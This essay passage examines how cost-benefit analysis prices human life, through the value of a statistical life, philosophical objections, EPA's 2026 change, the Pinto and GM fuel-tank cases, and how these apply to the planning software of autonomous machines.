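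The factor changes how much a life is worth relative to equipment, but one can still be traded against the other. At a factor of 3, a British company must spend up to £5.4 million per prevented death. In 2019 that was about $6.9 million, well below the $10.9 million that American officials used in their ordinary cost-benefit tests. A law that sounds stricter can therefore require less spending if its factor is applied to a lower value of life.

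There are good reasons for the test to favour safety. The company usually keeps the money it saves, while its workers or neighbours face the danger, and it often knows more about the danger than they do. Requiring the company to prove gross disproportion makes it harder to profit from an optimistic estimate. The same argument applies to the drone, which would ditch in the river at any factor above about 1.4. But engineers who put the test into a trajectory planner would have to choose the factor themselves, because the courts developed the test to judge employers' precautions, not split-second decisions by software.

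### Cases that strain the rule

Some equipment keeps people alive. Suppose an electrician touches a live part in a hospital's switch room and has a 1-in-50 chance of dying unless an automatic system cuts the power. Cutting it would give each of 30 patients on ventilators a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying while the backup supply starts. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 if the power stays on and 0.03 if it goes off. A system programmed to count the power supply only as property would cut the power and increase the expected number of deaths.

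The risk to the patients counts as a risk to human safety. But almost any loss might eventually harm somebody, and a company could exploit this by arguing that its profits pay for medical care. Designers could avoid this problem by counting only direct and foreseeable dangers, or by listing the equipment that needs special protection. The American launch rules use the second method and set separate limits for critical assets, which include anything the Secretary of Defense identifies as critical to national security. For the hospital, a better solution is to give each ventilator a reliable battery. If this reduced each patient's risk to 1 in 100,000, the system could cut the power and save the electrician at very little risk to anyone else.

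A worker may also choose to accept a risk. A carpenter who owns his saw may switch off the brake to cut aluminium, and he mainly endangers his own fingers. Respect for his choice is a reasonable objection to making him buy an expensive brake, at least if he understands the danger. That objection is much weaker for an employee whose boss chose the saw and who might lose her job if she complains. British employers must take reasonably practicable precautions even when a worker agrees to do without them.

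The launch rules permit ten times as much individual risk for people working nearby on other operations as for the general public. This allows for something like acceptance of risk, though the rules still set a limit for those workers. A machine cannot detect whether someone has agreed freely, but its designers can make accepting the risk a deliberate and temporary choice. SawStop's bypass does this by ending whenever the user restarts the saw.

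In the last case, a hypothetical robot in a glassworks is about to bruise a worker's hand by pressing it with a force of 150 newtons, slightly above the limit of 140. The only way to stop the robot in time is to cut power to the whole plant, which would let molten glass set in the furnace and cause $5 million of damage. CPSC valued a blade injury treated in a doctor's office or clinic at about $25,000, and a bruise is surely less serious. Even if that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, preventing the bruise would not justify a loss above $250,000. A sudden shutdown might also endanger other workers, so the robot's designers should make the comparison that the launch rules require before an abort.

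The software cannot be certain that the worker will only be bruised. With the American value of life and a factor of 10, the plant should stop if the worker's chance of death is above about 3.5 per cent ($5 million ÷ $142 million). It would therefore accept a 3 per cent chance of killing a worker in plain view to save a furnace, which many people would find outrageous. Engineers who agree could raise the factor as one person's danger grows, which would resemble Goodall's proposal, or set a limit on individual risk above which the value of the furnace no longer counts. They could also give the robot its own power switch, so that stopping its arm never requires stopping the furnace.

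## Objections to pricing life, and the replies

People who would refuse to risk a worker's life to save a furnace object to comparing the two in money at all, so they would not usually change their minds if engineers put a higher price on the worker's life. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have developed this objection into several arguments.

### Dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something else can replace it as its equivalent. A thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant held that persons have dignity because they can act on moral principles that they recognise for themselves. The objection to the VSL follows in four steps:

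1. Anything with a price has an equivalent that could take its place.
2. Nothing can take the place of a person.
3. The VSL puts a price on a person's life.
4. The VSL therefore treats people as replaceable, which they are not.

Defenders deny the third step. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report by the American research institute Resources for the Future, states that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". A woman who pays $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death has put a price on a little extra safety, as people do when they buy a bicycle helmet, and not on her life.

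This reply is harder to accept when a company decides for millions of people. Suppose a carmaker leaves a part out of 10 million cars, and the part would have prevented 20 deaths on average. Each road user's risk hardly changes, but the chance that nobody dies for lack of the part is only about 1 in 500 million. The company knows that people will die but not who they are, and Broome thought that this ignorance made no moral difference.

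Even so, the certainty that somebody will die does not turn the prices of many small risks into the price of a person. All 20 victims might have declined to pay for the part themselves, and the company does not think the money it saved replaces any of them. Kant's other demand, never to treat a person merely as a means, is a better test. The company can probably meet it if the people at risk also benefit from cheaper cars, but not if it has shifted the danger to people who gain nothing.

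The reply fails when a particular person is almost certain to die, because the VSL does not apply to risks that large. An engineer who assigned $14.2 million to a child lying in front of the car, and compared that figure with the cost of a crash, would be putting a price on a person, which Kant condemned.

The objection is also limited, because Kant's principle is much more useful for ruling out ways of treating people than for dividing a safety budget. If a person has no equivalent, another person is not an equivalent either, and it becomes hard to explain why a rescue service should save five people rather than one. Respect for persons does not determine how much a city should spend on guard rails.

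Kelman makes a related argument from rights in his 1981 article *Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A right lets people insist on certain treatment even when denying it would produce greater total benefits, and governments do not run cost-benefit tests on free speech or trial by jury. Kelman thinks a worker's right to a safe workplace has the same force. He doesn't regard such rights as absolute, and wants officials to deliberate when rights conflict.

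But a right to a safe workplace can't be a right to no risk at all, or no factory could open. One solution is to treat the right as a limit on each person's risk, and use the VSL to decide which further precautions to take once that limit is met. The American launch rules include such a limit.

### Different ways of valuing

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. They use a tool, love a friend and respect a stranger. In her view, willingness to pay is a suitable measure for things people buy for their own use, but it misrepresents the value of a life because it treats something people respect as a commodity.

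Anderson also denies that market choices show what citizens would endorse. A woman who takes a dangerous job to support her children has not declared what her life is worth, and she may still vote for stricter safety laws. Kelman similarly notes that people sometimes act on racial prejudice but support laws against discrimination, and that they may want public decisions to reflect more reverence for life than their private choices do.

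Kelman adds that wage studies rely on people who have few choices or who like risk. Suppose a typical worker would want an extra $2,500 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, but the people who take the dangerous jobs do so for $1,000. The study would produce a VSL of $10 million instead of $25 million. This bias is a good reason to distrust the official figure, but it supports raising the price of a life rather than refusing to set one.

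Anderson's broader argument needs a different answer. People have to choose even between things they value in different ways. A health ministry cannot fund every ambulance and every school nurse, so it has to choose between them. People can also rank two things without believing that they are the same kind of good, as someone does who misses a concert to sit with a sick friend without assuming that friendship and music can be measured in the same units.

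Economists go further and say that anyone who chooses has set a price. If officials approve a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion, they have in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Kelman replies that this reverses the order of reasoning. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials first set the value of a life, then use it to calculate the answer. Officials who deliberate instead may learn the figure only when someone works it out afterwards, so it played no part in their decision.

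That is a real difference for a committee considering one rule at a time. A trajectory planner can't work that way, because it scores thousands of paths using weights that must be set beforehand. Its designers have to deliberate first, then express the result as numbers or fixed limits.

Engineers need not take those numbers from wages, though. A panel of residents could decide how long a car should wait behind a cyclist on several specific streets, and engineers could choose weights that reproduce the panel's decisions. The exchange rate implied by those weights would then reflect a public judgment. This would answer much of Anderson's complaint about market choices, although she could still say that a single scale leaves out the difference between respecting people and using things.

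Kelman's last argument is that pricing something can make people value it less. He compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. He says that praise loses its worth when somebody pays for it, and that calling a thing "not for sale" helps protect its value. But his examples mostly concern things that people buy and sell, and nobody sells a life by estimating a VSL. Whether officials care less about deaths once they have a figure for them is a factual question, and Kelman offers anecdotes rather than measurements.

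### Who takes the risk and who gains

A person may accept a risk in return for a benefit, but a cost-benefit test weighs one person's benefit against another's loss, and the people in danger may have neither agreed to the risk nor gained from it. Kelman gives the example of air pollution that harms asthmatics and elderly people, who might be "sacrificed on the altar of somewhat higher living standards". The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling make a similar case in *Priceless* (2004), and add that willingness to pay depends on wealth, so relying on it tends to reinforce existing inequality.

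The standard reply to the objection about wealth is to use one value for everyone. Suppose a company's delivery drones can fly over a district with average incomes or take a longer route over a district where people earn half as much. Either route leads to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and the longer one costs $500,000 more (the figures are invented). If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the VSL is $14.2 million in the first district and $7.1 million in the second.

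| Route | Yearly cost with separate values | Yearly cost with one value |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, over the average district | $1.42 million | $1.42 million |
| Longer, over the poorer district | $0.71 million + $0.5 million = $1.21 million | $1.42 million + $0.5 million = $1.92 million |

With separate values for richer and poorer people's lives, the company would pay for extra fuel to shift the risk onto poorer people. A single value removes that incentive, but it does not make the outcome fair. If the poorer district lay on the shorter route, perhaps because the company had built its depot on cheap land, the company would still send every drone over it.

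Defenders therefore propose separate rules for fairness, such as a limit on any one resident's risk or a requirement to share flights between routes. This seems right, but it means that the VSL cannot decide the matter alone. A single value can also harm poorer people when they have to pay for the safety themselves. A rule that adds $142 to the price of a car, for a benefit worth $142 at the official rate, is a bad bargain for a buyer who needs the money for heating.

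The question of consent also affects the size of the value, which depends on who has the right to what. Kelman points out that people usually demand far more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Suppose residents would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk from their street, but would want $426 to let a company introduce it. The first answer gives a VSL of $14.2 million and the second $42.6 million. To choose between them, officials must first decide whether the residents were already entitled to the safer street.

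A city can't ask every pedestrian to consent to every passing car, but it can let voters decide on the rules and check that people who face the risk also share in the benefits. Someone who often walks but never uses a robotaxi may get nothing from faster ones, so a city could require robotaxis to be safer for pedestrians than the cars they replace.

### Many small gains against one life

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching.

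Scanlon argues that an action needs a justification that each person affected could accept. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain only of missing part of a match. No single person suffers all the viewers' disappointments, so their number doesn't strengthen any one complaint. A test based on willingness to pay, however, adds the disappointments together. If 20 million viewers would each pay $1 to avoid the interruption, the station should leave Jones where he is unless sparing him the hour of pain is worth more than $20 million.

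Programming a fleet of driverless cars to travel slightly faster raises the same problem. Suppose 2 million riders take 500 trips a year each, and the higher speed saves 20 seconds a trip but causes five more deaths a year. The riders save about 5.6 million hours a year, worth $121 million at the official American rate. That is $24 million for each death, so the change passes a cost-benefit test, even though five more people die each year to save each rider less than three hours.

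If the five victims' complaints decide the matter, the fleet must slow down. The same reasoning would then require further reductions in speed until the cars stopped moving. Scanlon did not want that result. He held that people may carry out useful projects that will predictably kill somebody, provided they take reasonable precautions, because banning all such projects would restrict everyone too much.

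Other philosophers who share his approach, such as Johann Frick, compare the prospects people face before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose the five deaths fall at random among 5 million people, the 2 million riders and 3 million others. Everyone's yearly risk of death rises by one in a million, an increase valued at $14.20 at the official rate. Each rider gains time worth about $61, so riders have a good reason to accept the change. The other 3 million face the same added risk but save no time, so they can reasonably object, even though each of them is unlikely to be harmed.

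Comparing prospects therefore allows small risks, but it again raises the question of who benefits. It may also permit too much, since a television station could argue that its staff would all have accepted, in advance, a tiny chance of being left in pain during a match. Most people would still expect the station to help Jones once he was trapped.

A car may act differently depending on whether it is programmed to add up gains or to compare people one by one. Suppose a car on a busy motorway detects something in its lane. The object is almost certainly a bag, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that continuing will kill a person. Stopping would be safe but would delay 1,000 people by ten minutes each.

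- **Adding up:** the delay costs about $3,630 in total and the risk is worth $1,420, so the car drives on.
- **Comparing one by one:** nobody loses more than $3.63 worth of time, which is much less than $1,420, so the car stops.

Stopping looks right if cars rarely do it. If cars stopped for bags so often that each motorist lost 33 hours a year, every motorist would have a serious complaint, because Scanlon's approach allows the losses within one person's life to be added together. The approach gives a person in danger strong protection without the absolute priority that would rule out driving. Engineers could follow it by using the ordinary exchange rate to set normal speeds, but ignoring other people's delay once the risk to one person passes a limit.

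### Comparing what safety measures cost

The case for explicit values is that hidden ones can be very low without anyone noticing. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave the journalist Clark Merrefield an example in *Q&A*. Until about 1980, American agencies valued a death mainly by lost earnings, at a few hundred thousand dollars. They called this the "cost of death" because "value of life" sounded sacrilegious. When the workplace safety regulator proposed a rule on hazardous chemicals, the calculated benefits were lower than the costs, and the White House budget office rejected it.

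Viscusi recalculated the benefits with a VSL of $3 million to $4 million, which increased them tenfold. By his account, the White House approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived. Using a higher, explicit price helped to protect workers who had been left in danger when a lower price was used under a more tactful name. Kelman could reply that the regulator had wanted the rule before it saw any favourable figure, but its judgment alone had not persuaded the budget office.

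Explicit figures also let officials compare one safety measure with another. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 American measures that reduce the chance of early death, adjusted them to make them comparable, and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life. The last column below shows how many years of life $2.8 million would save at each median cost.

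| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved | Years of life saved for $2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | 147 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 | 58 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 | 1 |
| All measures | $42,000 | 67 |

Despite these medians, a government might not save 147 times as many life-years by moving its whole toxin budget into medicine, because the cheapest treatments may already reach everybody who needs them. Controlling toxic substances also prevents illness and protects wildlife, which a count of life-years leaves out.

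A follow-up by researchers at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis looked at 185 measures. In one of their examples, cited by the American think tank NCPA, controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, a cost of $5.4 million for each year of life saved. In 1996 the researchers estimated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by shifting the money it was spending on the 185 measures to the most cost-effective ones.

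Even if the true figure is much smaller, it is still a large number of lives. Some politicians used the estimate to attack environmental rules, but Heinzerling pointed out that many of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so cancelling them would free no money.

The estimate supports comparing the costs of saving lives more directly than it supports putting a price on life. Officials can move money from a measure that costs $5 million per year of life saved to one that costs $50,000 without deciding what a year of life is worth. They need a price only to decide how large the whole safety budget should be, or to make separate agencies spend consistently when none of them can see the others' budgets. A table of costs per death prevented would likewise reveal most of a carmaker's inconsistent choices, though a company that writes such figures down risks public anger.

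### The agency that stopped pricing deaths from air pollution

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency ended its longtime practice of putting a dollar value on the early deaths that its rules prevented by reducing ozone and fine particles, tiny pollutants that damage the lungs and heart. According to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the agency had estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year.

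EPA (2026) explained the decision in an economic analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines. The agency said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average value, although the harm depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. It also thought the health effects became more uncertain as the air got cleaner. It will keep reporting emissions, but will put a value on the health effects again only when it has enough confidence in its models.

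The complaint about averages is reasonable, since a ton of pollution released beside a city probably does more harm than a ton released in a desert. But that is a reason to publish a range. The agency criticised its own past practice of giving single estimates "instead of just ranges", and then gave no range for health. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, notes that even an estimate as wide as $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than none.

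EPA's costs were uncertain too, but the agency still reported them in dollars. It did not know how many companies would build a new type of efficient turbine that the rule allowed to pollute more, so it assumed two to four every five years. From this it estimated a net saving of $33.8 million to $87 million for the industry. The saving includes 30 years of cheaper fuel for each turbine, but the emission figures stop in 2032. Resources for the Future points out that the agency wrote only a few lines about the uncertainty of the costs.

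At the transport department's VSL, $87 million equals about six statistical deaths. A reader who knew even roughly whether the extra pollution would kill one person or sixty could judge whether the saving was worth it. EPA's analysis links the pollution to premature death but does not estimate how many people will die. Omitting that estimate goes further than Kelman proposed. He opposed dollar values but accepted officials presenting the number of lives saved alongside the cost in dollars.

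Viscusi told Merrefield that the change was irresponsible and would probably not survive in court. In his view, the government was now saying that "your life is worth nothing", whereas even the old cost-of-death figures had been above zero. He is not a neutral judge, because he developed the measure that the agency had dropped. But the legal scholar Caroline Cecot makes a similar criticism in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). She thinks the administration is giving human health too little weight.

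The agency denies that it values lives at zero. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", a spokesperson told ABC News (2026). Jeffrey Holmstead, who once ran the agency's air office, told NPR, in a report republished by GBH, that the law does not require officials to weigh benefits in any particular way. He said some rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health effects without pricing them, but also that nobody can do a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis without trying to express both costs and benefits in money.

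Leaving out a figure has the same effect on a total as entering zero, so anyone who relies on EPA's net saving is giving the deaths no value, but an official who reads the whole analysis can still give them weight. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, whom NPR also interviewed, thinks benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. If he is right, removing the figure has not led officials to treat life as beyond price, which critics of pricing might have hoped it would.

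The episode does not show that the missing figure caused weaker regulation. EPA's turbine rule tightened some limits and loosened others, and the agency estimated that it would slightly reduce yearly nitrogen oxide emissions by 2032. Much larger changes followed. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollbacks alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings that EPA claimed. The administration might have made those changes whatever its economists calculated. The case also does not answer Anderson or Scanlon, since a government can count deaths carefully and still distribute them unfairly.

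Viscusi's point about zero applies more literally to a machine. An official can take account of a harm that is missing from a table, but a trajectory planner uses only what is in its cost function. If engineers leave out the risk to cyclists because they consider the estimate too uncertain, the car will drive as though cyclists could not be hurt.

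## What happened when companies wrote the price down

In the 1970s, engineers at two American carmakers wrote a dollar value for human life into their safety calculations. The documents later became public, and the anger they caused gives designers of autonomous machines a reason not to write down such a figure.

### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its petrol tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could burst it and start a fire. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the arithmetic from an internal Ford memo on reducing such fires:

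| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's analysts wrote the memo for the federal road-safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, corrected the usual story, in which Ford made this calculation for the Pinto and decided to let its customers burn rather than spend $11 a car. The analysts were studying cars that roll over, not cars hit from behind, and their 12.5 million vehicles were about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. The memo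 dates from 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, so it cannot explain why Ford put the tank where it did.

Schwartz traced Ford's $200,000 figure to the regulator's estimate of what a road death cost society. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says instead that Ford took it from typical court awards. Both kinds of figure consist mainly of lost earnings, so they are far below the value of a statistical life (VSL).

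These corrections do not clear Ford. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes crash tests in which the Pinto's tank failed at 21 miles an hour. The results reached the executives who approved production, and a former Ford executive testified that they went ahead to save money. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have fitted a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle and a better bumper, and left more space around the tank. The tank would then have survived a hit from a large saloon at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

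In May 1972 Lilly Gray's new Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway, and another car hit it at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, partly because the jury's figure was more than forty times the compensation. The appeal court upheld the smaller sum, which was about as much profit as Ford made in a day and a third in 1976.

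The appeal judges cited evidence that Ford had put off repairs by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". That evidence included a 1971 Ford report, separate from the famous rollover memo, on the savings from delaying even minimal changes. So the public may have been wrong about the memo but right that Ford had weighed safety against money.

The Pinto's safety record was mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's finding that its overall death rate was 8.7 per cent below the average for very small cars in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below it in 1976. In another comparison, from 1975 to 1980, its rate of deaths in rear-impact fires was about 22 per cent higher than in similar cars. That gap is uncertain because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has no fuel tank at the back, and some Pintos that Ford had already improved. Still, the figures are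 consistent with a car of ordinary overall safety with a badly placed tank.

### The General Motors memo

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a young engineer at General Motors (GM), calculated what fuel fires cost the company. According to Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo*, he counted roughly 500 people a year who burned to death in GM cars. At $200,000 each, that came to $100 million a year, or about $2.40 for every GM car on the road.

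Ivey also estimated what preventing the fires would be worth for each new car. The inputs that Viscusi gives, 55 deaths and 5 million cars, reproduce his answer:

55 × $200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $2.20

Ivey warned that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively", but a company that followed his figure would have rejected any repair costing more than $2.20.

The memo resurfaced after a speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind and the car caught fire, severely burning Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend. Their lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank nine inches further from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The punitive damages were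 later reduced to about $1 billion.

Viscusi thinks GM set the value of a life too low. Using a VSL of $7 million, typical of research at the time of the trial, he values the prevented deaths at $77 per car. He compares this benefit, in 2000 prices, with a cost of $8.59 that may be in 1970s prices, which would exaggerate the gap. In 1979 prices the benefit would be about $32, still nearly four times the cost, provided that moving the tank prevented all 55 deaths. With a higher value for a life, GM would have chosen the safer design.

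Viscusi counted ten cases in which American carmakers had lost punitive awards of at least $100 million, and five of those cases featured an analysis of this kind. This does not show that the analyses caused the awards, because he started from the largest verdicts and did not count the cases that companies with similar analyses won. In one smaller case, a Texas court threw out a punitive award against Ford over a seat-belt part because the regulator had analyzed such parts and found them acceptable.

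### Viscusi's mock jurors

Experiments can separate the effect of an analysis from everything else in a trial. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave 489 jury-eligible people different versions of an invented case, and a follow-up study added 206 participants. In the versions compared here, a carmaker had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten deaths, which works out to $4 million per death. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

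| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each death at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each death at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Made an analysis but never used it (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that such analyses had improved other safety features (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

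The company that had weighed costs against lives faced a larger penalty than one that had not, and using a higher value of life increased the penalty further. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and went above it to send a message, which would explain why using the official value did not help the company.

The experiment also changed what the company knew. In the version without an analysis, managers thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant. A company that has calculated the expected deaths can't claim to have believed that. Some participants may therefore have been punishing the company for knowing about the danger, which is reasonable, rather than for doing the analysis.

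The company was also less innocent than Viscusi implies. A change costing $4 million per death prevented was not worth making if a life was valued at the regulator's $3 million, but it was worth making at the $7 million Viscusi uses against GM. Jurors who thought the company should have made the change were therefore right by his preferred measure, though this does not explain why they punished the most careful analysis most heavily.

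The participants answered individually, whereas real jurors deliberate together. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports related experiments in which state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

### Taboo trade-offs

Viscusi's main explanation is hindsight. Jurors see a dead child and an $11 part, but not the millions of cars that never caught fire. The psychologist MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the experiment did not test this. People show hindsight bias when they learn of an outcome and then overestimate how predictable it was. All of Viscusi's participants knew about the deaths, so hindsight alone cannot explain why their awards differed. MacCoun thought the results might reflect a conflict between the values of risk analysis and ordinary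 ideas of justice.

Psychological research on taboo trade-offs supports this interpretation. A taboo trade-off exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two sick children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

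The same thing could have happened to the carmaker, since a written analysis is evidence of long deliberation. The theory also fits the last row of the table, where the company said it had turned down this change in favour of others that might save more lives at less cost. That made the decision look more like a choice between some lives and others, and the median award fell to the level for a company with no analysis.

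Tetlock's findings explain the anger but don't show whether it is justified. A hospital that never compared transplants with its other needs would probably let more patients die. But people may reasonably distrust an administrator who hesitates, because they suspect he wants an excuse to keep the money. A carmaker that profits from leaving out a part invites the same suspicion.

### The law asks for the same weighing

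American courts often judge negligence by a comparison much like Ford's. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. The owner should have taken a precaution, Hand wrote, if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause.

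In Ford's rollover figures, B, the cost of the change, is $11 a vehicle, and the expected loss is $49.5 million spread over 12.5 million vehicles, or about $3.96 each. Under this formula, Ford would not have to make the change. But the American VSL for 2012, $9.1 million, is worth about $1.8 million in 1973 prices. At that value per death, the expected loss rises to about $27 a vehicle, and Ford would have to make the change. The threshold is roughly $690,000 per death. The formula therefore gives little protection to people on the road if companies take L from court awards.

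Courts also weigh costs against dangers when deciding whether a product's design is defective. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court clarified its approach in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the risk-utility part of its test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would cost or make worse. In California, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits are greater. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz thought this approach encourages manufacturers to consider such trade-offs, but that many hesitate to do so because juries find the trade-offs unconscionable.

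A lawyer could answer that the law is consistent. The Grimshaw jurors heard that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. Punitive damages required a conscious disregard for other people's safety, not just a defective design. On this view, a company may weigh a precaution and reject it for good reasons, but it deserves punishment if it knows the precaution is worthwhile and rejects it to protect its profits.

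The distinction is sensible, but an engineer can't count on a jury to draw it. In Viscusi's experiment, the company that used the regulator's method and figure received the largest penalty.

### Weights in code as evidence

The weights in a driverless car's planner are a more exact record than either memo. A court can order a company to hand over its code, and an expert witness can then calculate how much delay the planner counts as equal to one death. The company also could not dismiss the figure as one engineer's own exercise, because the planner would have used it on every trip.

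In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit a parked vehicle in Florida in 2019, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her companion. The jurors put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. The case concerned the system's design and Tesla's warnings, not a weight placed on human life, but it shows how closely a court may examine what a car recorded.

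Designers therefore have a selfish reason to leave the trade-off implicit. They could train a planner without writing down an exchange rate, or never work one out. This protects them less than it seems to, because plaintiffs' experts could still infer the rate from simulator tests, and 85 per cent of Viscusi's mock jurors wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis. In California, a company that had never compared its design's benefits with its dangers would also struggle to prove that the benefits were greater.

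People can also die when a company avoids putting risks in writing. Some GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that GM had compared the recall's cost with the deaths it could prevent. GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch. At $9.1 million each, preventing them was worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the figure to $455 million.

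Viscusi suspects that GM learned from the earlier verdicts to avoid such comparisons, though he acknowledges that nobody has established the link. His calculation also relies on deaths counted afterwards, which GM would have had to predict in 2007. But a company that discourages its engineers from writing the word "safety" is unlikely to make that prediction.

He proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company analysed a design by the federal government's methods, used the official VSL and found that a precaution was not worth its cost, it could use the analysis in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it against the company. If the analysis favoured the precaution and the company left it out, the company would lose this protection. To discourage concealment, he would divide the penalty by the chance of being caught. If that chance were 1 in 10, GM's penalty for the 13 deaths would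 be about $1.18 billion, rather than the $35 million fine it paid.

A company bound to the official value of life could still get the answer it wanted by underestimating the probability of a crash, which is multiplied by that value. Viscusi suggests that companies could file their analyses with the transport department for approval, which would help if officials checked the probabilities against real crashes. For a driverless car, officials would also have to check who bears the risk, because the planning software could pass Viscusi's test overall while shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians. A safe harbour for planning software should therefore protect a company only if it discloses the risk to each group.
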